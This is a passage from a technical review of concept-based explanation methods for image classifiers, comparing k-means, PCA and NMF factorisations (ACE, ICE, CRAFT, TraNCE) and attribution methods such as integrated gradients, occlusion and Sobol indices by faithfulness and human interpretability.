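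Safaai and colleagues also grouped the filters twice, once by the measures of input and overlap and once by the measures of the task. The two groupings barely matched, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.020, where 1 means identical groups and 0 is the level expected by chance. However, these groups contain filters with similar scores, and two filters with equal overlap scores need not respond to the same things. The result supports the general distinction between overlap and use, but it doesn't directly test clusters like the one around filter 446.

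They also found that a redundant filter in an early layer tends to have a single near-duplicate, while one in a later layer is more often replaceable by a combination of many filters. FD-CAM and the CRP clustering both compare filters in pairs, so they would miss much of the redundancy in later layers.

### Ranking filters by activation or by relevance

Grouping filters by their activations would be safer if strong activation showed that a network uses a filter. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2022), in *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*, tested whether it does in networks that outline objects or draw boxes around them. They treated each filter as one concept and ranked the filters by activation (the mean or the maximum) and by relevance (computed with three versions of LRP and with the plain gradient).

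They then tested each ranking with concept insertion and concept deletion, which they call concept flipping. They averaged the results over several layers and 100 predictions per network. Higher is better for both scores, unlike the deletion scores in the FD-CAM table. The ranges below cover the different versions of each ranking.

| Network | Flipping, by relevance | Flipping, by activation | Insertion, by relevance | Insertion, by activation |
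|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNet (outlines) | 4.32–4.90 | 2.91–3.03 | 4.96–5.65 | 3.63–3.72 |
| DeepLabV3+ (outlines) | 2.52–3.66 | 2.10–2.11 | 2.62–3.77 | 2.36 |
| YOLOv5 (boxes) | 1.81–2.39 | 1.43–1.46 | 2.38–2.78 | 2.09–2.15 |
| YOLOv6 (boxes) | 1.09–1.45 | 0.83–1.00 | 1.19–1.72 | 1.15–1.35 |

Relevance gave the more faithful ranking in every case except insertion on YOLOv6, where the gradient scored 1.19 and mean activation 1.35. The concepts were the same single filters throughout, so differences in grouping could not affect the deletion curves.

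Dreyer and colleagues attribute the result to other objects in the image. A filter for giraffe skin fires on every giraffe in the image, but only one of them is inside the box being explained. Relevance starts from that box, so it leaves out much of the activity that played no part in the prediction.

The experimenters also switched off several related filters together. YOLOv6 seemed to rely on dogs to detect frisbees. Switching off its dog filters lowered the frisbee score by about 6% in pictures with a dog and had no significant effect in pictures without one. These filters don't respond to frisbees at all, so a search for filters that respond to the object being detected would miss them.

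### Groups linked across layers: NeurFlow

Cao, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *NeurFlow*, a method presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, combine the two considerations. They first select neurons by their influence and only then group them by what they respond to. (A "neuron" here is a whole filter when the layer is convolutional.)

To explain a class, they cut its pictures into roughly 2,500 patches of three sizes. The 50 patches that activate a neuron most define what it responds to. For each target neuron, they look for core neurons, the small group in the layer below whose removal would most change which patches are in that top 50. Trying every group would take too long, so they score each neuron with integrated gradients, which averages the gradient as activations rise from zero to their actual values. They keep the 16 neurons with the largest absolute scores. The search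 begins at the output unit for the class and works downwards.

The grouping allows for neurons that respond to unrelated things. Cao and colleagues first divide each neuron's 50 patches into clusters of similar patches, judging similarity by the average activations of the layer's filters. They then cluster these patch clusters across all the core neurons. Neurons with patches in the same final cluster form a group, so a neuron that responds to both petals and bees can belong to two groups.

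Finally, they link the groups in adjacent layers. The weight of the link from neuron s to the j-th patch cluster of target a is

w(a, s, j) = T(a, s, j) / Σ |T(a, s′, j)|

where T is the integrated-gradients score over those patches and the sum runs over all core neurons s′ of a. Adding these weights over the members of two groups gives the link between the groups.

Cao and colleagues tested the method on ResNet50 and GoogLeNet, another ImageNet classifier. For each of 50 targets, they compared the core neurons with 100 random sets of neurons, at set sizes of 10, 30 and 50. In every layer tested, removing the core neurons changed the target's top patches more, on average, than removing random neurons did. They also measured the whole network's accuracy on 50 classes. Masking the core neurons down to one late layer of GoogLeNet reduced accuracy to nearly zero, while masking equal numbers of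 random neurons had little effect. Keeping only the core neurons preserved accuracy much better than keeping only random ones.

An experiment tested whether 16 core neurons were enough by adding 50% more, chosen by a different importance score. The extra neurons made almost no difference in ResNet50, but in GoogLeNet they improved performance by 25% at one layer in the most demanding setting.

To test the links, they removed 500 random combinations of neurons and correlated the effect on a target with the sum of the neurons' scores. When they removed one neuron at a time, the correlation was above 0.6 in every layer of both networks and almost perfect in some layers of ResNet50. It weakened as the sets grew towards 50 neurons. Interactions like those in min(1, x₁ + x₂) would produce such a decline, because the individual scores would no longer add up to the joint effect, but the experiment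 doesn't establish the cause.

These tests support the choice of neurons more than how they are grouped. Masking 16 neurons has the same effect on accuracy whether the explanation presents them as 16 concepts or as three. Testing the grouping would require keeping the same neurons, shuffling them between groups of the same sizes, and checking whether the explanation got worse.

An experiment on the class "bee" tests the grouping more directly, because it masks one group at a time. In a late layer of ResNet50, Cao and colleagues found groups for pink petals, green backgrounds and bees. In pictures that the network had wrongly labelled "bee", the petal and background groups were often active, and masking either one changed the prediction. Masking random neurons had a negligible effect. The pictures whose bee score fell most when a group was masked contained that group's feature. This is good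 evidence that the groups affect the output in the way their labels suggest, but without a comparison to shuffled groups we can't tell how much the clustering itself contributed.

Their measure of whether a group is active in a picture is less convincing. It takes the geometric mean of the neurons' activations, each divided by its maximum, so it falls to zero if any neuron is inactive. That suits neurons that have to fire together but gives the wrong answer for redundant ones. If the output is min(1, x₁ + x₂), with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the output is still 1, but the group counts as inactive. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a single neuron can distort the measure and apply it only to the five neurons nearest the centre of each group.

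### The number of groups

Merging filters also requires choosing how many groups to form. Huang, Lai and Yue (2025, revised 2026), in *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, varied this number in a concept bottleneck model, a network that first predicts human-labelled attributes and then uses them to predict the class. They used CUB, a collection of bird pictures with labelled attributes, and added a training term that encourages filters to respond like others in their group and unlike the rest.

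They scored the groups on two properties. Coherence is high when the filters in a group correlate most strongly with the same attribute. Coverage is the share of an attribute's relevant filters that lie in its main group. The integrity score is √(coherence × coverage).

| Number of groups | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.940 | 0.858 | 0.860 | 0.985 |
| Coverage | 0.511 | 0.443 | 0.294 | 0.149 |
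| Integrity score | 0.693 | 0.617 | 0.502 | 0.383 |

The integrity score fell from 0.693 with 8 groups to 0.383 with 64, entirely because coverage fell; coherence was slightly higher with 64. Much of this follows from the definitions. If every filter formed its own group, coherence would be 1, but an attribute with 20 relevant filters would have a coverage of 1/20. Putting the whole layer in one group would make coverage 1, whatever the filters responded to.

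The score measures how coherently the groups match human labels, not how faithful they are. Huang and colleagues calculate it from correlations between activations and labels, so it does not measure how the network uses the filters to produce its output. A cluster like the one around filter 446 could score well if "button" were one of the labels. They also trained one new network for each number of groups, so the four scores come from four different networks rather than four groupings of the same one.

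## One layer grouped three ways: k-means, PCA and NMF

When concepts are sets of filters, a filter belongs to a set entirely or not at all. Factorisation removes this restriction by making each concept a direction with a weight for every filter. Researchers have mostly used k-means, PCA and NMF to factorise the activations of image classifiers. All three can run on the same activations, so we can compare their groupings while keeping the network and layer fixed.

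### One formula, different constraints

Fel and colleagues showed that the three methods solve the same problem under different constraints. Put the activations of many pictures into a matrix A, with one row per picture and one column per unit. Then look for concept directions V and coefficients U that minimise

‖A − UVᵀ‖²

which is the squared difference between A and UVᵀ, added up over all entries. Each column of V is a concept, and each row of U lists how strongly the concepts are present in one picture. Mathematicians call this dictionary learning, with V as the dictionary.

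Without a constraint, infinitely many solutions fit equally well, because one can mix the columns of V in any reversible way and undo the mixing in U without changing the product UVᵀ. So a good fit to the activations isn't enough to determine the concepts.

*Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the three methods with a pair of filters, one for mouths and one for eyes. Suppose a layer has these two filters, and three pictures have the activations (4, 0) for a mouth, (0, 4) for eyes and (4, 4) for a face with both. We ask each method for two concepts.

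| Method | Constraint | Concepts | How the mouth picture (4, 0) splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | each row of U contains a single 1 and otherwise zeros | (4, 2) and (0, 4) | 1·(4, 2), which is wrong by 2 on eyes |
| PCA | VᵀV = I, so the directions are orthogonal and have length 1 | (1, 1) and (1, −1), before scaling | 2·(1, 1) + 2·(1, −1) |
| NMF | no negative numbers in U or V | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 4·(1, 0) |

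K-means assigns each picture to exactly one concept, the centre of its cluster. The face must share a cluster with the mouth or the eyes (both fit equally well), and the table shows it with the mouth. The mouth picture then gets eyes it doesn't contain, and the face loses half of its eyes. A third cluster would make the fit exact, but "face" would then be a separate concept with no stated connection to mouths or eyes.

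PCA fits all three pictures exactly, but its concepts are "mouth and eyes together" and "mouth rather than eyes". It also allows negative numbers, so deleting a concept can leave a negative activation. Removing the concept (1, 1) from the mouth picture leaves (2, −2), but a filter followed by a ReLU never outputs −2. The deletion test would then measure how the upper part of the network, g, responds to an activation that cannot occur.

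NMF also fits exactly, and its concepts are the mouth and the eyes. Because NMF only adds nonnegative components, deleting one never produces a negative activation. Each concept matches a single filter here only because the example gives each facial feature its own filter. If the network spread mouths over fifty filters, the NMF direction for mouths could include all fifty.

By the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem, no other set of k directions reconstructs the activations better than PCA's. But PCA captures variation, and one usually subtracts the average activation first, as *ConSim* (2025) does when it applies these factorisations to text models. Fel and colleagues point out that PCA may therefore overlook a dog's head as a concept for the class "dog" if every picture contains one. Finding the best NMF solution is computationally intractable, so in practice one alternates between improving U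 and improving V until neither changes much, and different starting points can lead to different concepts.

### ACE: clusters of image segments

Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, used k-means to find concepts without asking people to collect examples of each one. Their method, ACE, cuts pictures of one class (50 were enough) into segments at three resolutions, with 15, 50 and 80 segments per picture, which range from patches of texture to whole objects. It enlarges every segment to the network's input size, records the activations at a late layer and clusters them. It then drops segments far from the centre of their cluster, on the assumption that they are meaningless or belong to something rare in the class. Finally, ACE ranks the clusters by their TCAV score, the share of the class's pictures for which the class score rises when the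 activation moves slightly towards the concept.

Ghorbani and colleagues ran ACE on 100 ImageNet classes with Inception-V3, a convolutional classifier. Thirty people correctly picked the odd one out of six images 99% of the time with ACE's concepts and 97% of the time with hand-labelled concepts. Some rankings were surprising. For "basketball", the players' jerseys mattered more than the ball, and 48 of the 50 training pictures the researchers inspected contained a jersey.

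They also tested how the concepts affected the network's output, using 1,000 new pictures. The five most important concepts alone recovered about 80% of the original accuracy, and removing them made the network misclassify more than 80% of the pictures it had got right. In another test, they pasted segments from a class's four most important concepts at random places on a blank picture. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network recognised more than 80% of these collages.

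The segments clearly contain much of the evidence that the network uses. But Ghorbani and colleagues added and removed image regions, not directions in the layer. They also compared ACE's ranking only with random and reversed orders of the same concepts, so a different clustering of the segments might have done just as well.

### ICE: running the network on the concepts

Zhang and colleagues objected that the network's prediction can't be recovered from ACE's explanation. ACE discards some segments and replaces the others with cluster centres, and it doesn't record how much information this loses. Their alternative, ICE, factorises the layer's feature maps directly. A feature map has one activation vector for each position in the picture, and ICE makes each vector a row of A, so a concept's coefficients also show where in the picture it occurs.

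The factorisation is invertible in the sense that multiplying U by Vᵀ gives back an approximate feature map, which one can feed into g. If only average pooling and a linear classifier follow, the logit splits into

Σ ūᵢ (vᵢ·w) + r̄·w + b

Here ūᵢ is concept i's coefficient averaged over positions, r̄ is the average of what the factorisation left out, and w and b are the class weights and bias. Concept i's weight, vᵢ·w, is the same for every picture. The error in the logit is exactly r̄·w.

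Zhang and colleagues measured fidelity by comparing the network's output f with its output f̂ on the reconstructed feature map. For classification, they counted how often the two outputs predicted the same class. For the scores, they used the relative error, Σ|f − f̂| / Σ|f|.

K-means, PCA and NMF were fitted separately to each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and each of the 200 bird species in CUB, with a ResNet50 for each dataset. The number of concepts ranged from 5 to 50 in steps of five. PCA had the best fidelity on both measures and k-means the worst. NMF was close to PCA, but the gap widened as the number of concepts grew. More concepts made the reconstructed outputs more faithful. With 30 or more, replacing the original network with the reconstruction lowered accuracy by 2–5% for PCA and NMF.

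PCA's definition did not guarantee its lead. PCA minimises the whole residual, but the error in the logit depends only on the part of the residual along the class weights w. In the earlier example with activations (3, 1), keeping the direction (1, 1) retained more of the activation than keeping (1, −1) but gave a worse logit. In these two networks, at least, reconstructing more of the activations went together with reconstructing more of the output.

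### People could match NMF concepts but not PCA's

Zhang and colleagues then tested how well people understood the concepts. A participant saw a picture with one concept highlighted and chose the matching concept from five candidates from the same class, each illustrated with five example pictures. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The survey was completed by 157 people, each assigned to one network and one factorisation, and the analysis excluded anyone who scored below 20%.

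| Network and data | NMF | k-means | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet50, CUB | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

NMF beat PCA in all three settings (p < 0.001). K-means also beat PCA on both ResNet50 networks (p < 0.001), but not on Inception-V3 (p = 0.754), although Zhang and colleagues state the result in general terms. NMF's advantage over k-means was significant only on Inception-V3 (p = 0.019).

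Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. On ImageNet with ResNet50, the PCA group was about as confident as the NMF group (78.3% and 77.7%) but got roughly half as many answers right. People were noticeably less sure of PCA's concepts only on the bird pictures.

PCA may have done worse partly because of how the study displayed concepts. Participants saw only example pictures with high coefficients, so they never saw what the negative end of a direction stood for, and "mouth rather than eyes" is hard to recognise from mouths alone. The k-means condition clustered positions in the feature map, whereas ACE clusters image segments, so the study tested ACE's grouping rule but not ACE itself.

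The methods therefore ranked differently on fidelity and interpretability. PCA reproduced the output best but was the hardest to understand. NMF was somewhat less faithful than PCA, but people could match its concepts much more often. However, the loss of 2–5% in accuracy applies to explanations with at least 30 concepts, while the participants saw five of ten concepts per class. An explanation that short would be less faithful.

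### CRAFT: splitting a concept at an earlier layer

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) keeps NMF but changes its input. It collects the pictures that the network assigns to a class, including those it gets wrong, because the aim is to explain the network and not the labels. It then cuts the pictures into rectangular crops and enlarges these to full size. The crops don't need the filler that surrounds ACE's irregular segments, which can affect the activations, and modern networks are often trained on crops.

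Each crop's activations, averaged over positions, form one row of A, and NMF factorises A into 25 concepts. To explain a new picture, CRAFT keeps the concept directions fixed and finds the non-negative coefficients that best reproduce the picture's activations. It ranks the concepts with Sobol indices, which measure how much of the output's variation depends on each concept.

In one example, a ResNet50 labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel". The two most influential concepts were dirt, which is common in pictures of the class "shovel", and ski pants, which people often wear when they clear snow.

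Fel and colleagues also criticised ICE for treating grass at the bottom of a picture and grass at the top as separate concepts. This criticism is hard to reconcile with ICE's procedure, which fits a single set of directions to all positions.

CRAFT's main addition to the grouping is recursion. A classifier's later layers give images of the same class similar activations, so concepts that were distinct in earlier layers can merge into one that nobody can interpret. To split such a concept, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops in which the concept is strongest, goes back to an earlier layer and runs NMF on only those crops' activations. The directions it finds are the sub-concepts.

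In a test with 36 machine-learning experts and 37 other people, participants looked for the odd one out among five crops. The experts' accuracy was 70.2% for concepts and 74.8% for sub-concepts, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.18). The other participants' accuracy rose from 61.1% to 67.0% (p = 0.043). When asked whether a crop fitted better with its sub-concept or with the parent concept it also belonged to, both groups chose the sub-concept about 75% of the time. A sub-concept contains a narrower selection of crops, so we would expect some preference for it.

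Recursion also changes what the explanation describes. If two sub-concepts have completely merged at the later layer, everything above that layer receives the same input for both, so the network's decision can't depend on the difference between them. The split then only helps explain how the network arrived at the merged concept.

Another experiment comes closer to testing faithfulness. People studied a network's predictions with explanations, then predicted its answers on new pictures without explanations. The utility score is their accuracy divided by the accuracy of people who trained without explanations, so a score above 1 means the explanations helped.

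| Task | CRAFT, concepts only | ACE |
|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 1.38 | 1.15 |
| Kinds of leaf | 1.12 | 1.05 |
| Red fox or kit fox | 0.88 | 0.78 |

CRAFT's concepts helped people more than ACE's on the first two tasks. On the fox task, people did worse with either method than with no explanation. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of replacing k-means with NMF, because CRAFT also uses crops instead of segments and measures importance differently.

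### Five measures on three networks

Fel and colleagues (2023) compared the factorisations without those other differences. They applied k-means, PCA and NMF to the penultimate layers of EfficientNetV2, ResNet50 and MobileNetV2, using ten ImageNet classes and 16,000 images per class. These images were presumably crops, since ImageNet has only about 1,300 training pictures per class. The results for ResNet50 were as follows.

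| Measure | PCA | NMF | k-means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error (lower is better) | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Sparsity (higher is better) | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.95 |
| Instability (lower is better) | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Distance between distributions (lower is better) | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Out-of-distribution score (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

The reconstruction error is the size of A − UVᵀ relative to the size of A. The theorem above guarantees that PCA has the lowest error, but NMF's error was within 0.03 of PCA's. The methods ranked in the same order on the other two networks.

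Sparsity is the share of coefficients that are zero. K-means scores 0.95 because it is constrained to give each picture one of the 20 concepts. PCA gives every picture some amount of every concept.

The instability measure compares concepts extracted from different subsets of 1,000 images. It pairs the concepts that match best and calculates how much the paired directions differ in cosine similarity. A method with a high score produces different concepts depending on which images are used. The measure somewhat favours k-means and NMF, because two directions without negative numbers can't have a cosine below zero. The sign of a PCA direction is also arbitrary, since v and −v describe the same axis, and a comparison that doesn't allow for this counts a flipped sign as a complete change.

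The last two measures test whether the reconstructions look like real activations. The distance between distributions is how far, on average, the points in the cloud of activations would have to move to turn it into the cloud of reconstructions. Fel and colleagues expected k-means to do badly on this measure because it collapses the activations onto a few centres, but on ResNet50 it tied with NMF. The out-of-distribution score measures how far each reconstructed activation lies from the nearest real ones. K-means does well because a cluster centre tends to have real activations close by, while PCA can produce negative values.

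Fel and colleagues concluded that NMF strikes a balance, and on ResNet50 it never ranked last of the three methods. But the data don't show how much added stability would justify a given loss in reconstruction. Someone who cared mainly about stability and realistic reconstructions could reasonably choose k-means from the same table.

### The missing comparison of outputs

Each of the five measures compares either activations with their reconstructions or one set of directions with another. None of them uses the network's output, so they can't show whether the 0.57 that NMF fails to reconstruct matters to the class score.

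Fel and colleagues chose NMF based on these measures and used it in all their later tests, including concept deletion, concept insertion and μFidelity. Those tests therefore compared ways of scoring NMF concepts and did not include PCA or k-means.

Running the same tests on all three groupings would not have closed the gap, because the tests don't measure what a factorisation leaves out. They start from the output on the reconstruction, g(UVᵀ), and measure how it changes as concepts are removed. At the penultimate layer, where Fel and colleagues proved several attribution methods optimal, a factorisation that had lost most of the evidence for a class could therefore still reach a perfect μFidelity.

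CRAFT's appendix contains deletion and insertion curves for NMF, PCA and two other factorisations. Fel and colleagues used them to compare two rankings of the same concepts, and to show that Sobol indices rank concepts better than TCAV scores whichever factorisation one uses. The area under a deletion curve depends on how a grouping divides up the output as well as on how faithful the grouping is.

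ICE's fidelity test rightly compares the network's output on the original activations with its output on the reconstruction, and PCA did best on it. The case for NMF is therefore that it is nearly as faithful as PCA and much easier to understand. That is a good reason to prefer NMF for explanations that people will read, but it isn't evidence that NMF's concepts are the ones the network uses.

Later studies still chose extraction methods mainly by how well they fit the activations. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) added sparse autoencoders to the common formula. In these, a small network computes U from A, and only a few coefficients per picture can be nonzero. On four large vision models, the autoencoders reconstructed activations better than variants of NMF at the same sparsity. Ordinary NMF works only on activations without negative values, so it could not be used.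 But when they retrained one kind of autoencoder with a different random seed, the average cosine similarity between matched concepts was only about 0.5. They interpreted this as roughly half of the concepts surviving and the rest being new. They also checked whether the concepts recover known classification directions, which brings the evaluation closer to the output.

The preferred method also changes with the setting. *Interpretable 3D Neural Object Volumes for Robust Conceptual Reasoning* (2025) compared the three factorisations, with 20 concepts each, inside a classifier that represents objects as three-dimensional volumes. Accuracy was 99.39% with PCA, 99.36% with k-means and 99.25% with NMF, compared with 99.5% for the original classifier. Differences this small give little reason to prefer any of the three. The study used k-means because it did best on sparsity and on a distance score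 intended to measure faithfulness. K-means scored 0.32 on the distance measure, and NMF did worst at 0.83.

*From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) also chose a form of k-means rather than a sparse autoencoder, because of the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity. *FACE* (2025) argues that ordinary NMF can produce concepts that look meaningful to people but miss the features the model relies on. To link the concepts to the model's output, it adds a term to the factorisation that keeps the model's predictions on the reconstruction close to the original ones.

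## Eight attribution methods on the same concepts

After choosing NMF, Fel and colleagues kept the concepts fixed and varied the attribution method, which shows how much faithfulness depends on the importance scores it assigns.

### From pixels to coefficients

Attribution methods, which researchers first developed for pixels, measure how the class score responds when the pixels change. Fel and colleagues applied these methods to concepts by feeding the reconstruction uVᵀ into the rest of the network, which makes the score a function of the concept coefficients u alone, y = g(uVᵀ). Any method that scores pixels can then score concepts, and there may be 25 concepts instead of some 50,000 pixels.

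The simplest score is the gradient:

φᵢ = ∂g(uVᵀ)/∂uᵢ

The gradient along vᵢ measures how fast the class score rises when the activation moves slightly in that direction. ACE's TCAV score is the share of pictures for which this gradient is positive. If moving towards "stripes" raises the zebra score in 40 of 50 zebra pictures, the TCAV score is 0.8. TCAV ignores the size of the rise, so a concept with a tiny positive effect on every picture scores 1.

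Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the coefficient:

φᵢ = uᵢ · ∂g(uVᵀ)/∂uᵢ

A concept absent from the picture then scores zero, however sensitive the network is to it. Under certain conditions, including that the network has no bias terms, the result matches that of one version of relevance propagation.

A gradient describes the network only at one point, and it can be zero where the output has levelled off. *OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026), which applies integrated gradients to trace concepts back to pixels, gives this as the reason for averaging over a path. For concepts, the path usually runs from no concepts at all to the actual coefficients:

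φᵢ = uᵢ · ∫₀¹ [∂g/∂uᵢ at αu] dα

Here α scales all the coefficients up together from 0 to 1. Fel and colleagues approximated the integral with 30 points.

Occlusion removes one concept and records how far the score falls:

φᵢ = g(uVᵀ) − g(uVᵀ with uᵢ = 0)

Sobol indices, which CRAFT uses, come from a branch of statistics called sensitivity analysis. One multiplies each coefficient uⱼ by its own random number mⱼ between 0 and 1, computes the score Y, and repeats this many times. The total Sobol index is

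Sᵢ = E[ Var(Y | every mⱼ except mᵢ) ] / Var(Y)

The numerator is the average variance that remains after fixing the multipliers of all the other concepts. The index includes the concept's interactions with the others. An interaction between two concepts counts towards both, so the indices can add up to more than 1.

Fel and colleagues adapted four other methods. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over slightly perturbed copies of u, and VarGrad takes the variance of those gradients. RISE averages the score over random masks that leave concept i at full strength. HSIC switches concepts on and off at random and measures the statistical dependence between a concept's presence and the output. Their experiment includes eight of the nine methods they adapted.

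### Why four methods are optimal at the penultimate layer

At the penultimate layer, the logit of the reconstruction is a sum with one term per concept:

y = b + c₁ + … + cₖ, where cᵢ = uᵢ(vᵢ·w)

Fel and colleagues proved that four methods achieve the best possible deletion and insertion scores here: gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE.

In deletion, removing a set of concepts lowers the logit by the sum of their terms, so the best n concepts to remove are those with the n largest terms. The best set of n + 1 concepts contains the best set of n, so removing concepts in order from largest term to smallest gives the lowest possible logit at every step, and therefore the smallest area under the curve. The same argument shows that insertion should add the largest term first. Fel and colleagues express this in terms of matroids, mathematical structures in which always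 taking the best next item gives the best overall result.

The four methods all rank the concepts by cᵢ. The gradient of the logit with respect to uᵢ is vᵢ·w, so gradient × input, which multiplies this by uᵢ, gives cᵢ. The gradient is the same everywhere on the path, so integrated gradients also give cᵢ. (Fel and colleagues' derivation has an extra factor of ½, which appears to be a slip but affects neither the ranking nor μFidelity.) Removing concept i lowers the logit by cᵢ, which is its occlusion score. RISE gives cᵢ/2 plus a constant that is the same for every concept.

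A second theorem shows that all four methods also reach the highest possible μFidelity, 1, because the drop in the logit is exactly the sum of the removed terms. RISE's constant does not lower this score because every set contains the same number of concepts.

Both theorems are about logits. A class's probability also depends on the other classes' logits, and removing a concept changes those too, so the best order for the logit may not be the best order for the probability.

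### Why the plain gradient can fail

The plain gradient is vᵢ·w, without the coefficient uᵢ. In the earlier two-filter layer, with activations (3, 1), it happens to rank the filters correctly when the class weights are (1, −2), but not when they are (1, 2).

| | Filter 1 | Filter 2 | Logit as filters are removed in this order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 2 | 5, 3, 0 |
| Gradient times input | 3 | 2 | 5, 2, 0 |

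The gradient ranks filter 2 first because its class weight is larger. But filter 1 is three times as active and contributes more to the logit. Removing the two filters one at a time gives the gradient a μFidelity of −1, the worst possible value.

The gradient also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. A factorisation fixes only the product uᵢvᵢ, so we could describe filter 1 by the direction (3, 0) with a coefficient of 1 instead of (1, 0) with a coefficient of 3. Its gradient then rises from 1 to 3 and the ranking reverses, although neither the network nor the concept has changed. Gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and Sobol indices stay the same.

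The other gradient-based methods do no better here. Because the gradient is constant, SmoothGrad reduces to the plain gradient, and VarGrad is zero for every concept, so it can't rank them. A concept's TCAV score is the share of pictures with a positive gradient. Since the gradient vᵢ·w is the same for every picture, this score must be 0 or 1, so it only separates concepts that support the class from those that don't.

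Sobol indices are missing from the theorems for a different reason. At the penultimate layer, the index is cᵢ² divided by the sum of all the squared terms, which loses the sign of cᵢ. If three concepts contribute 3, 1 and −2, the Sobol order is 3, −2, 1. After the first concept is removed, removing the −2 concept raises the logit from −1 to 1, whereas removing the 1 concept would lower it to −2. The loss of sign doesn't matter when every concept supports the class.

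### CRAFT's test of Sobol indices

The CRAFT experiments came before these theorems. Fel and colleagues argued that neural network gradients are noisy, and that TCAV scores should therefore become less reliable the further a layer is from the output. They ranked the same NMF concepts by Sobol index and by TCAV score, then removed or restored the highest-ranked concepts on more than 100,000 images. The Sobol ranking gave steeper curves for both deletion and insertion.

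The result is good evidence against ranking concepts by TCAV scores, but TCAV was an easy method to beat. If the factorisation was at the penultimate layer, most concepts would have had tied TCAV scores, whether or not the gradients were noisy. The test didn't include occlusion or gradient times input, so it doesn't show that Sobol indices are worth the extra computation.

Based on the later comparison, Fel and colleagues used integrated gradients, with NMF at the penultimate layer, for the rest of their work. *ConSim* cites the theorem and uses gradient times input, which is the simplest of the four optimal methods and requires the least computation.

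### When more layers follow

The four methods can give different scores when non-linear layers follow. One case is the earlier example with output min(1, x₁ + x₂), when both concepts equal 1.

| Method | Concept 1 | Concept 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Occlusion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Sobol index | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

Gradient times input fails here, as occlusion does, because the output has levelled off at 1. Integrated gradients capture the first half of the path, where the output was still rising, and their sum equals the output. The Sobol indices also detect both concepts, but they add up to more than 1 because they count the interaction twice.

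The proof of optimality also fails, even for a method that detects every concept. Suppose the output is 0.6·x₃ + min(1, x₁ + x₂) and all three concepts have the value 1. If we remove one concept, the best choice is x₃, which lowers the output from 1.6 to 1.0. If we remove two, the best choice is x₁ and x₂, which lowers the output to 0.6. The best pair doesn't contain the best single concept, so no ranking is optimal at every step.

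### Four blocks of ResNet50

Fel and colleagues measured how faithful the attributions were at different depths. For ten ImageNet classes, they factorised the activations after each block of ResNet50 from B2 to B5, the last block. At each block, they scored eight attribution methods by concept deletion, concept insertion and μFidelity. On average, all three measures improved towards the end of the network.

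The theorems predict the high scores at B5, the penultimate layer. Earlier blocks leave more non-linear layers in g, so the effect of removing several concepts can differ more from the sum of their separate effects. But the concepts also differ between blocks, because each block had its own factorisation. Fel and colleagues found that their measures of concept extraction, such as reconstruction error and stability, also tended to be better at the last block. The attribution methods can therefore be compared fairly within a block, but the trend across blocks reflects both better attribution and different concepts.

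The gain also has a drawback, because an explanation at B5 accounts for much less of the computation than one at B2. A lower score at B2 doesn't make the explanation less useful to someone who wants to know how the network recognises a wheel.

### TraNCE: depth and the number of concepts

In *TraNCE*, Akpudo, Gao and colleagues (2025) found the same trend with depth using a different measure. They replaced NMF with a variational autoencoder, a pair of small networks in which one compresses the activations into a few coefficients and the other rebuilds the activations from those coefficients. The rebuilt activation need not be a weighted sum of fixed directions, as it is with UVᵀ. They argued that this suits classes that look alike, because the features that separate them are related in non-linear ways.

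Their Faith score averages two measures, Fidelity and Coherence, which compare the network's predictions on the original activations with its predictions on the rebuilt ones. Fidelity is based on ICE's relative error, apparently reversed so that higher is better. Coherence measures how closely the two series of predictions vary together. Neither uses the importance scores, so Faith evaluates the grouping and not the attribution.

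Akpudo and colleagues varied the number of concepts from 8 to 32 at four layers of ResNet50 and InceptionV3. Faith was highest at the deepest layer, and adding concepts raised it only marginally. The increase may be small partly because Faith averages fidelity with coherence, which halves any gain in fidelity when coherence barely changes. In their main comparison, coherence was between 98.8% and 100% for every concept method on ResNet50.

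Fidelity alone is therefore more informative. These are the results for four ImageNet classes on ResNet50, with 32 concepts.

| Method | Australian kelpie | Chihuahua | Macaw | Eagle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE (k-means) | 91.1% | 90.3% | 90.4% | 92.5% |
| ICE with NMF | 95.2% | 94.3% | 95.2% | 96.8% |
| ICE with PCA | 97.4% | 96.6% | 98.0% | 98.7% |
| CRAFT (NMF) | 97.6% | 98.2% | 98.8% | 98.6% |
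| TraNCE | 97.9% | 98.4% | 98.3% | 98.2% |

TraNCE beat CRAFT on the two dogs and lost to it on the two birds, in each case by at most half a percentage point. This only weakly supports Akpudo and colleagues' claim that a valid factorisation should be non-linear. ICE and CRAFT differed by up to 3.9 points, although both use NMF. The input to the factorisation seems to have mattered more here than whether the reconstruction was linear.

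The optimality theorems for attribution assume that the logit is a sum of one term per concept, which requires both a linear reconstruction and a linear classifier. TraNCE's reconstruction is non-linear, so the theorems can fail for its concepts even at the penultimate layer.

### A network built to make the sum exact

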